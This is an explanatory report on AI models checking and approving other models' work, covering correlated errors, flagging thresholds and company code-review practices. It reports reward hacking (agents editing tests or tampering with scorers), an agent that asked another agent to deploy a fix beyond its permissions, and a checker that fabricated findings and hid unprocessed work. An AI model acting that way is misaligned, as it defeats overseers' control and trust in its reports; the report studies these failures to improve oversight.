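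The obvious safeguard is to have someone who knows the goal approve the brief before the work starts. People seem to read short plans, judging by how often Claude Code's users reject them, and one approval can cover hundreds of items made from the same brief. The model can also compare the brief with an independent record, if there is one. For example, comparing it with a budget for 2,000 discounts would have revealed the mistake of emailing 30,000 people.

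### Harm that appears only across many items

A support department lets a model approve goodwill credits of up to $50. Over two months, it approves 30 credits of $45 for the same customer, each with a reasonable explanation, and finance discovers the $1,350 total only when it reconciles the accounts. Similarly, payment reminders may each be polite and accurate but still amount to harassment when a customer receives eleven in a week.

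The checking model checks each item separately and, in the usual setup, keeps no record of earlier ones. A person who works through the same queue every day may recognise a customer's name the third time it appears. Twenty people sharing the queue probably won't, so the human check was not necessarily better.

A checking model can miss most errors when it is given too many documents at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro searched 60 documents for 180 planted errors. It found 50% of them when it read one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. It did not report that it had failed to process everything, and it listed errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel". He and colleagues found that models also did worse on longer documents. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from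 40% to 17% as the length rose from about 2,500 words to about 50,000.

In both experiments, the errors were within individual documents. The results show that a model can lose track of a large batch, but they don't measure how often it would miss harm caused by a combination of items that are each acceptable alone.

Simple code is the better tool when a company knows what to count. It can add up the credits for each customer, count the messages to each recipient or compare refusal rates between regions. But it only checks for patterns somebody has already thought of, so a person has to read a month's approvals together from time to time to find the unexpected ones.

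### Work that passes its test and defeats its purpose

An AI agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that software teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed. A check on free space would have passed, and the other team would have discovered the problem at its next build.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan of what researchers call reward hacking. An agent does this when it meets the measure of success without doing the job, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary it should respect. In December 2026 Gray Swan published how often 20 models do it. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

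| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the leading models could easily change. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

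These rates are for makers and don't measure how often a checker would notice. A company needs both numbers. If an agent cheats on 8% of its tasks and the checker catches three-quarters of those cases, undetected cheating affects 2% of all tasks. Choosing a different maker could reduce that figure more than improving the checker would.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested whether automated checkers could catch faults planted in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A majority vote among model judges caught 87%, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. In nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, the agent had correctly ordered nothing but had never retrieved the laboratory result that would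 have justified the decision. The same shortcut might give the wrong answer for another patient.

Models can be good at recognising crude cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could edit the test files or write in the expected answers. A model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and tests hidden from the agent added little to detection. Less obvious cases are harder to catch. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses a model to look for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some instances.

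A checker should see the record of what the agent did, because the agent's own summary may make a shortcut sound reasonable. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes, and suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In the same tests, simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the rate of cheating by 87.7%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. A company could, for example, deny the agent permission to edit the tests or the approval policy.

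Text inside the item under review can also sway a checking model's verdict, a weakness for which Gray Swan maintains a separate benchmark.

### Findings the checker suppresses

Sometimes a model identifies a possible error but leaves it out of its report. For example, a model checking a change to a company's invoicing code might identify a possible rounding error in some tax amounts, but give it only a one in five chance of being real. If that is below the model's reporting threshold, the change passes. When a customer's accountant later finds the discrepancy, the review log may well show that the model had already identified it. *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes an AI system for reviewing scientific papers, reports that in some of the system's failures, it had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the final review.

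OpenAI has published the rule behind its own threshold. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a finding is worth raising when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, and the reviewer should favour findings with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of verifying − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is real. The cost of verifying is the time a person spends checking it. The cost of a false alarm is the further damage if the finding is wrong, such as an unnecessary code change or a developer who stops reading the comments.

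Suppose the tax finding has a 20% chance of being right and, if right, would save 10 hours of repairs. Checking it takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another 2 hours. The expected value of flagging it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.1 hours, so the model drops the finding, even though one in five findings like it is real.

OpenAI knowingly let its code review tool miss some errors so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. This is a reasonable choice for a tool that advises a human reviewer.

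A flag is worth more when the model decides alone, because no human reviewer is there to catch the error without it. If the tax error takes 20 hours to deal with once it escapes, and a reviewer would find half of such errors unaided, a flag saves 10 hours on average, as in the example. Without the reviewer, the same flag saves the full 20 hours, and its value rises to 0.2 × 20 − 0.5 − 1.6, or +1.9 hours. Verification may take longer, because somebody has to open a change they would otherwise never have seen. Even if verification takes a full hour, the flag is still worth 1.4 hours.

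Setting the formula to zero gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth raising:

(cost of verifying + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

The threshold in this example is 2.5/12, or about 21%, with a reviewer and 2.5/22, or about 11%, without one. For an error that would waste 500 hours, it is 0.5%. A single threshold for all work will therefore suppress too many flags where the stakes are high, even if it suits routine changes.

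OpenAI uses different settings for different purposes. When it trains models to write code, it sets its automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier used for both training and deployed review could fail at both. They also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, as a company does when it lets a change merge because the model reported no problems.

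A company can keep a high threshold for the comments its developers read and set a lower one for withholding approval. But about eight of every nine findings escalated near the 11% threshold will be false, and the people who receive them may soon start approving without checking. The formula also depends on the model's estimate of its own chance of being right, which may be poor. To test that estimate, the company can have someone investigate a random sample of the suppressed findings each month. If the model gave a group of findings a 20% chance of being real and half of them turn out to be real, it has been dropping errors that it should have reported even under OpenAI's rule.

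## Why the maker and the checker fail together

A second checking model usually catches a smaller share of the first one's misses than of other errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others and models tend to miss the same ones. If each model misses 20% of errors, the share that gets past both is therefore usually higher than the 4% (20% × 20%) a company might expect.

Suppose 100 errors reach the two models. Fifty are easy, such as a misspelled product name, and both models catch all of them. The other 50 are hard, and each model misses 40% of those. Each model therefore misses 20 of the 100 errors, and 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 get past both. That is twice the 4 expected from multiplying their overall 20% miss rates, even though neither model saw the other's verdict.

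When two checks have the same miss rate m, the share of errors that gets past both is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0 the two checks miss the same errors only as often as chance would produce, and at ρ = 1 they miss exactly the same ones. A company can measure ρ by running both checks on a set of known errors, taking the share that both missed, subtracting m² and dividing by m(1 − m). In the example, that gives (0.08 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or 0.25. The table shows the effect on two checks that each miss 20%.

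| ρ | Errors that pass both checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At ρ = 0.5, the second check still cuts escaped errors from 20% to 12%, but a company that planned for 4% will see three times that many.

The gap widens with every check. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a case where half of the work starts out wrong, each check misses 30% of errors and ρ is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the work that passed five of them would be wrong. With correlation, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. Each check removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so those left for the next check are harder to catch. If the checker always misses the same 5% of errors, repeating the check will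 never remove them. Extra checks also reject some sound work, and in some conditions a long chain removes good work faster than bad. The theory is simplified, since it treats all the checks as equally good and represents everything they share with one number.

### Errors that the maker has already passed

The formula applies even though most companies have one maker and one checker, because a modern maker usually checks its own work before handing it over. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports that phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that reach a checker are therefore mostly ones that the maker considered and accepted, or never thought to question.

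A checker is likely to accept a maker's errors if the two models are similar. Suppose a maker writes "cancel any time" on a subscription page because most subscription pages include it, but this company requires a month's notice. A checker trained on the same web pages is likely to accept the phrase for the same reason.

Recall may therefore be higher on planted errors, which most of the studies in the previous section used, than on the errors a company's own maker produces. Han argues that any measurement has to use the maker's own errors, and cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. OpenAI has similarly reported lower recall for its code reviewer on model-written code.

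Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly in *Verification Mirage*. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged whether its own answers were correct. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers. In a second test, every model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how easy each error was to accept, the researchers found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

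These were small open models that often failed at reading scans, so the size of the effect may be different for a leading model reading a price page. But the study's design rules out the simplest explanation, that the models were just too lenient.

### What two models have in common

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

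Two models can be expected to choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figure, since two accurate models would give the same right answer and both be marked wrong. Even so, a checker that would have given the same wrong answer as the maker is unlikely to object to it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, in some cases most of all for models from the same provider.

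In their analysis, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

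Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the question through a measure of similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA counts only agreement beyond that:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1%, so they would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

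Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation arose because the judges were more similar to accurate models than to inaccurate ones. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% correct against 41%). They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

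Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, but a more recent one suggests that the problem remains, even between checkers of quite different design. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds made the same 5,003 judgments, on material ranging from chemistry answers to learners' essays, and their verdicts were compared with human labels. From each of seven sets of graded criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which a decision model called Jev had been most confident. Three language models judged these 84 items and repeated Jev's error in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 50%. For a second decision model, Perplexity's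 Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

This matters for companies that plan to let a cheap model decide the cases where it has high confidence and send the rest to a better one. When the cheap model is confident but wrong, the case never reaches the better model, which would have missed most of these errors anyway. In the study's simulations, such arrangements usually saved money but beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points when the fallback was an inexpensive language model.

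Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. Where several people labelled each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items those people disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect the rubrics. The human raters followed each benchmark's own instructions, while every model used criteria the researchers wrote, which may have left out conventions the raters knew. On the essays, people gave one of the top two grades 36% of the time, while Jev and the language models each did so at most about 4% of the time. If an incomplete rubric caused this difference, a company that gives three models the same incomplete rubric will get the same mistake from all three.

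Training can link checkers more directly. The Decider's developers published code that uses a GPT-5.6 model to label some of the Decider's training examples, and one of the three language models in the comparison was another GPT-5.6 model. A buyer who chose the Decider and that language model from different vendors would probably not know about the link.

Shared context gives the maker and checker models more in common, as when both work from the same mistaken brief. The checker needs a record of what the maker did, but if it also reads the maker's reasoning, it starts from an argument for the answer it is supposed to test.

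The evidence is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) to check agents' work against detailed requirements. The models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. Suppose overlap means the errors two models share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, and each model is wrong a fifth of the time. Chance alone would then produce an overlap of 11%, and the observed overlaps would correspond to an error correlation, ρ, of between 0.1 and 0.2.

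But those errors include false alarms as well as misses. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements. A strict checker's false alarms can't overlap with a lenient checker's misses, so the low overlap is partly due to different levels of strictness. Adding the strict model would catch more errors, but it would also block more sound work.

### Preference for a familiar style

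*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested whether models favour their own writing when judging text. It compared each judge's preferences with those of people and of six unrelated judges, and found some extra preference for the judge's own model or family in most pairs.

Other work finds much less self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may judge anyone's answer to it poorly, so a simple count of its wrong votes for itself will look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared such votes with a control group across 37,448 evaluations and found that only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded the control. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist correct fixes to their own drafts and found little or no such resistance.

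When a model does seem to prefer its own work, style may explain it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63% and 64% of the time. When only one solution included a written description of what the code did, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. After the researchers put all the code into a uniform style, no significant self-preference remained. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data on whether models prefer text by models to text by people, and found that the models shared a preference for model-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own.

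Using a checker from another vendor would not remove that shared preference. In a company where both people and models write copy, the models' copy might be approved more easily for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. However, these studies mostly compare two texts, whereas an approver decides whether a single text may go ahead. The medical-image experiment suggests that a model can miss its own factual mistake even if it doesn't favor its own prose.

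### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, engineers of safety-critical systems hoped to avoid software failures by having several teams write the same program independently, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. The method, called N-version programming, relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs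 failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such tests from the programs' individual failure rates.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. A maker's own checking does much the same today. They concluded that N-version programming might still work, but less well than its theory predicted. Even so, its supporters objected strongly enough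 that the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agent systems didn't prevent shared failures. Of 158 pairs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common fault was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

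Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions, because majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting removed that program's mistakes very well, but the worst groups of three still failed 419 times because their members shared a fault.

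### One update and many firms

Correlation also affects when errors escape. Suppose 20 reviewers check 500 items a day, 25 of them faulty, and miss 10% of the faulty ones, so about 2.5 errors escape each day. If one reviewer becomes careless and misses twice as many, the total rises to about 2.6. If a single model with the same 10% miss rate reviews every item and an update doubles that rate, the total rises to 5 overnight.

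The company may not know that the model has changed. In the decision-model study, most requests named a model but not a fixed version, and the researchers warn that later requests under the same names may return different verdicts. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigated incidents but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. Using a fixed model version lets a company choose when to take such a risk, though vendors eventually retire old versions.

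Similar items tend to fail together as well. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a checker that graded eight answers to the same maths question, and found a correlation of 0.53 between its errors. The number of independent verdicts that n correlated ones are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which here is 8 ÷ 4.71, or 1.7. If a checker behaves the same way with advertisements, a manager who rereads eight versions from one campaign learns little more than from rereading two. It would be better to sample one version from each of eight campaigns.

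When many firms use the same checker, they can all miss the same error in the same week. Thirty banks might publish loan pages without a newly required warning because the model they share learned the old rule. Kim and colleagues simulated a related situation in hiring, where each firm used a model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms chose their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with fewer than 1% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. This measures how similar the models' decisions are, not how wrong they are, because 20 firms that ranked applicants perfectly would all have rejected the same 75%. For an approver, agreement does harm only where the shared answer is wrong. A shared checker also has the advantage that one correction can reach all 30 banks at once.

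### How much each remedy helps

The best second check is not always the one with the lowest miss rate. When the rates differ, the share of errors that passes both checks is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the first check misses 20% of errors. Adding a similar model that misses 15%, with a correlation between their misses of ρ = 0.6, would leave 11.6% of errors uncaught. Adding a weaker but quite different check that misses 35%, with ρ = 0.05, would leave 8%.

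**Another vendor.** Lu and colleagues measured a checker's gain, meaning how much more accurate the work it passed was than everything the maker produced. For the strongest models tested, the gain was largest when maker and checker came from different families and very small when a model checked itself. The more similar the two models were, the more likely the checker was to accept wrong answers, even across families. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 problems. Combining solutions by majority vote achieved 43 to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and under 30% when all the solutions came from one model.

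Changing vendors helps, but most of the correlation remains. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. If misses behave in the same way, two checks that each miss 20% of mistakes would both miss about 10% in the first case and 8% in the second. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a higher average of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families, making them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and the panel did no better than its best member. Kohli's items were sentence pairs whose human labels were often contested, which may raise the correlation. Individual pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so a company should measure the pair it plans to use instead of judging by vendor.

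Starting the checker in a new session takes little effort and keeps the maker's reasoning from influencing it, but models in the medical-image study still favoured their own errors even then. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

**Narrow specialist reviewers.** Clinton describes several review agents at Anthropic, each with one narrow focus and access to records of past incidents. Clinton prefers them to a single general reviewer partly because "they do not share biases and blindspots". The article gives no data for this, and the evidence here makes it unlikely if the agents run on the same model or closely related ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the instruction style or the model family did not eliminate shared errors. Claude also writes about 80%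 of the code that Anthropic merges, so the maker and checkers may share errors too.

Specialists can still catch more problems than a single general reviewer, because each focuses on one kind. But dividing the work this way provides less of a second opinion. If only the security agent looks for security flaws, the performance agent is unlikely to catch those the security agent misses. Clinton also says that another reviewer can catch one agent's mistake, but that requires their tasks to overlap. Anthropic also uses conventional code scanners, tests of fixed requirements such as "user A can never read user B's data", and human review of a sample of approvals.

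Running the work through a tool helps when the result doesn't depend on what the model already believes. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more in maths and logic than in factual recall. Testing an answer in maths or logic can be easier than finding it, but in factual recall the checker needs the same knowledge as the maker. Jin and colleagues applied this idea to images. Their method turns a disputed answer into one specific visual question, such as which side a mark is on. The model answers it without seeing either proposed diagnosis, and the method then compares the result with both. With the same model, this reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the proposed answer.

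A test is only as independent as the source of its expected result. An agent that confuses the two circles will probably write a test that expects the wrong circle, and the faulty program will pass. Writing the expected result in a different form helps a little. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if they were written in one language and 21.9% if they were written in two. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. An expected result from a person or an existing record would be more independent of the maker's misunderstanding.

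**Fixed rules.** A rule that compares every price with the approved list flags any mismatch, however plausible the wrong price looks. In the clinical test described earlier, adding a rule-based checker to a panel of models raised the share of faults caught from 87% to 97%, so the rules caught about three-quarters of what the panel had missed. None of the changes of model or instructions described above had nearly as large an effect. But a rule covers only what somebody has written down, and if the approved list contains a wrong price, the rule will pass it every time.

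A person can supply knowledge that no model has, such as the promise to the German customers, but only by paying attention. In Anthropic's test, people caught very few of the commands the model had let through.

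## Code review: what companies that let models approve changes report

Anthropic, Intercom and Meta each let models approve some code changes without a human reviewer, and each has published favourable results. OpenAI has published figures on a model that reviews its code. Many of these results are revert rates, the share of merged changes that a team later undoes. A low revert rate can result from good checking, but also from easy changes or from a team fixing faults without reverting the changes.

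### One change at Anthropic

The fullest account comes from the team that builds Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the route a typical change takes. For example, an engineer might ask Claude to add a setting that hides the timestamps in a user's history.

Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the app and runs a linter, a program that looks for common coding mistakes. A second agent then reads the change in a fresh session. Once the pull request is open, automated checks repeat the tests on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents search the change for bugs, other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the findings that pass the vote appear in order of severity. A separate review covers security. An unresolved finding from either review also blocks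 the merge, which is stricter than the default in the review product Anthropic sells.

A classifier then reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The timestamp setting would probably need none. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the process, lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks as parts of the code that always need a person's approval. It makes sense to protect these three because reverting a billing change does not refund the customers it overcharged, a broken auto-updater could stop the team from delivering its own repair, and a bad edit to the checks could switch off the safeguards for every later change.

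After approval, the change joins a queue that reruns the checks on the newest version of the code, because two changes that work separately can break each other. The setting starts behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get the setting first, then customers who take the latest version, and finally those on the slower "stable" version. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble and can turn off the flag, revert the change or write a fix.

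If the new setting erased some people's history, Anthropic's own staff would probably lose theirs first, and the team could switch the setting off quickly. The AI approver is therefore deciding on releases that the company can mostly take back. A company that lets a model approve an email to 30,000 customers can't take the email back once it is sent.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, with no increase in reverts or incidents. That human can be the author, so a colleague may never see the change. Wang argues that asking whether a person read the code is a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Volume is part of the reason for the policy. In Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September.

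The process has had problems. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Two people would have lost patience and talked long before that. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the test score rises.

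### Fewer reverts per change

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%, for example from 50 among 1,000 merged changes to 60 among 2,000. Both published figures are minimums, so the actual number may have risen or fallen. The share matters to an engineer deciding whether to merge one more change, but customers care how often the app breaks, which depends on the total number of faults.

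The revert rate can also fall when the code is no better. Suppose a team builds ten features, each in one pull request, and reverts one of them. The rate is 10%. If agents split the same work into 20 pull requests and one is still reverted, the rate is 5%. The rate also misses faults that a team handles by switching off a feature flag or writing a quick fix. And changes merged in September had less time to be reverted before Wang's post appeared in mid-October than earlier changes did, unless the team counted only reverts within a fixed number of days.

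Comparing June with September also can't separate the effect of AI approval from the effects of everything else that changed that summer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process". Still, the team doubled its output and reverted a smaller share of it, which would be surprising if dropping human reviewers had let in many serious faults.

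Clinton reports Anthropic's estimate that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its website for using Claude. Those bugs all got past the checks in place at the time, so the estimate suggests that the new checks catch some bugs the old ones missed. It can't show what Anthropic loses when it removes a human reviewer, because the bugs that reviewers caught never became incidents and aren't in the sample. The estimate may also be too high, because Anthropic's review agents can look up records of past incidents, and Clinton does not say whether the company hid those records from them for this test.

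paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in the Claude Code process is Claude. In paddo's own projects, a model from another company also reviews changes. Over about five weeks, 51 of these reviews followed a Claude review of the same change, and 29 of them found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the system counted twice after a payment timed out. About one in four of the other models' findings were wrong. As paddo acknowledges, the numbers are rough. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, some of the code changed between the two reviews, and Claude decided which findings were real. A second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, and paddo gives no figures for that. The result fits the evidence that models share blind spots, but it is too small to say how much another vendor's model would add.

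### Claude Ship and its policy file

Anthropic released Claude Ship on 23 November 2026, which lets customers set up something similar. It adds two agents alongside the existing code reviewer. PR Steward repairs failed checks and responds to review comments, and Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals decides whether to approve changes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship*, calls this the most delicate part of the product and notes that GitHub gave Copilot a similar approval power in September.

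A team writes its approval policy as a list of rules in a file stored with the code. Each rule specifies which files it covers, how many people must approve, and whether Claude may approve or only comment. If several rules apply to one change, the strictest wins. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, billing code needs approval from two people, while test data needs approval from one person once the code review passes. Anthropic compares the file to a smarter CODEOWNERS, a list on GitHub of who must review changes to which files.

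A rule can also depend on a classifier's answer to a plain-language question, which could help with the $32 subscription price. A team could ask whether a change alters a price or a promise to customers, and require human review whenever the answer is yes. The classifier still wouldn't have any information about the promise to the German customers, but it would send the change to the product manager who knows about it. But human review would then depend on a model's answer. If Claude is the classifier and also wrote and reviewed the change, all three steps could fail for the same reason.

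Some of the protection depends on settings outside the policy file. Rules can't use the results of automated tests, so the team has to require those separately on GitHub. The approval check blocks a merge only if the team marks it as required. Like Cursor's agent, Claude Approvals ignores edits to the policy in the pull request it is judging. But anyone with permission to merge a policy file into the main version of the code can turn the feature on, so a company should decide who approves changes to that file. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in a mode that only shows what the agent would have decided.

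*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes /ship, a command for individual developers. It opens a pull request, reviews the change if Anthropic's code reviewer hasn't already done so, fixes the findings it judges valid, and handles comments and failed checks for up to seven days. The developer's own Claude session therefore decides which criticisms to accept, which is a weak check if models tend to judge their own errors too leniently. Its review also doesn't use the team's rubric in REVIEW.md. Osmani mentions one useful safeguard: /ship won't commit changes to files that set rules, including anything in the folder that holds the approval policy.

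### Intercom's figures

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer service software company Intercom, reports that in the company's two main codebases, agents drive over 93% of pull requests, and AI approves over 19% of all pull requests with no human reviewer. The AI approver evaluates about 60% of all pull requests, so it doesn't approve most of those it evaluates.

Separate agents check whether the description explains the problem, whether the code matches the description, and whether the code is safe and logically correct. The approver rejects large changes and returns them to the engineer to break up. During a test on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line text edit. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake, then discovered that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. The example shows that text edits are not always low-risk, and that it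 helps to have a checker that will search the whole codebase to review one line.

Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. Downtime is a better measure than reverts because customers notice it. But the improvement came during a nine-month effort to double the productivity of Intercom's whole research and development organisation, and AI approves only about a fifth of the changes. Downtime also depends on how quickly a company repairs faults, and Intercom's merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average. Intercom adds that code changes to its product didn't cause most of its largest outages, so reviewing those changes could not have prevented those outages.

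The company's most striking figures are its revert rates:

| | AI-written code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Backend | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend | 0.22% | 2.00% |

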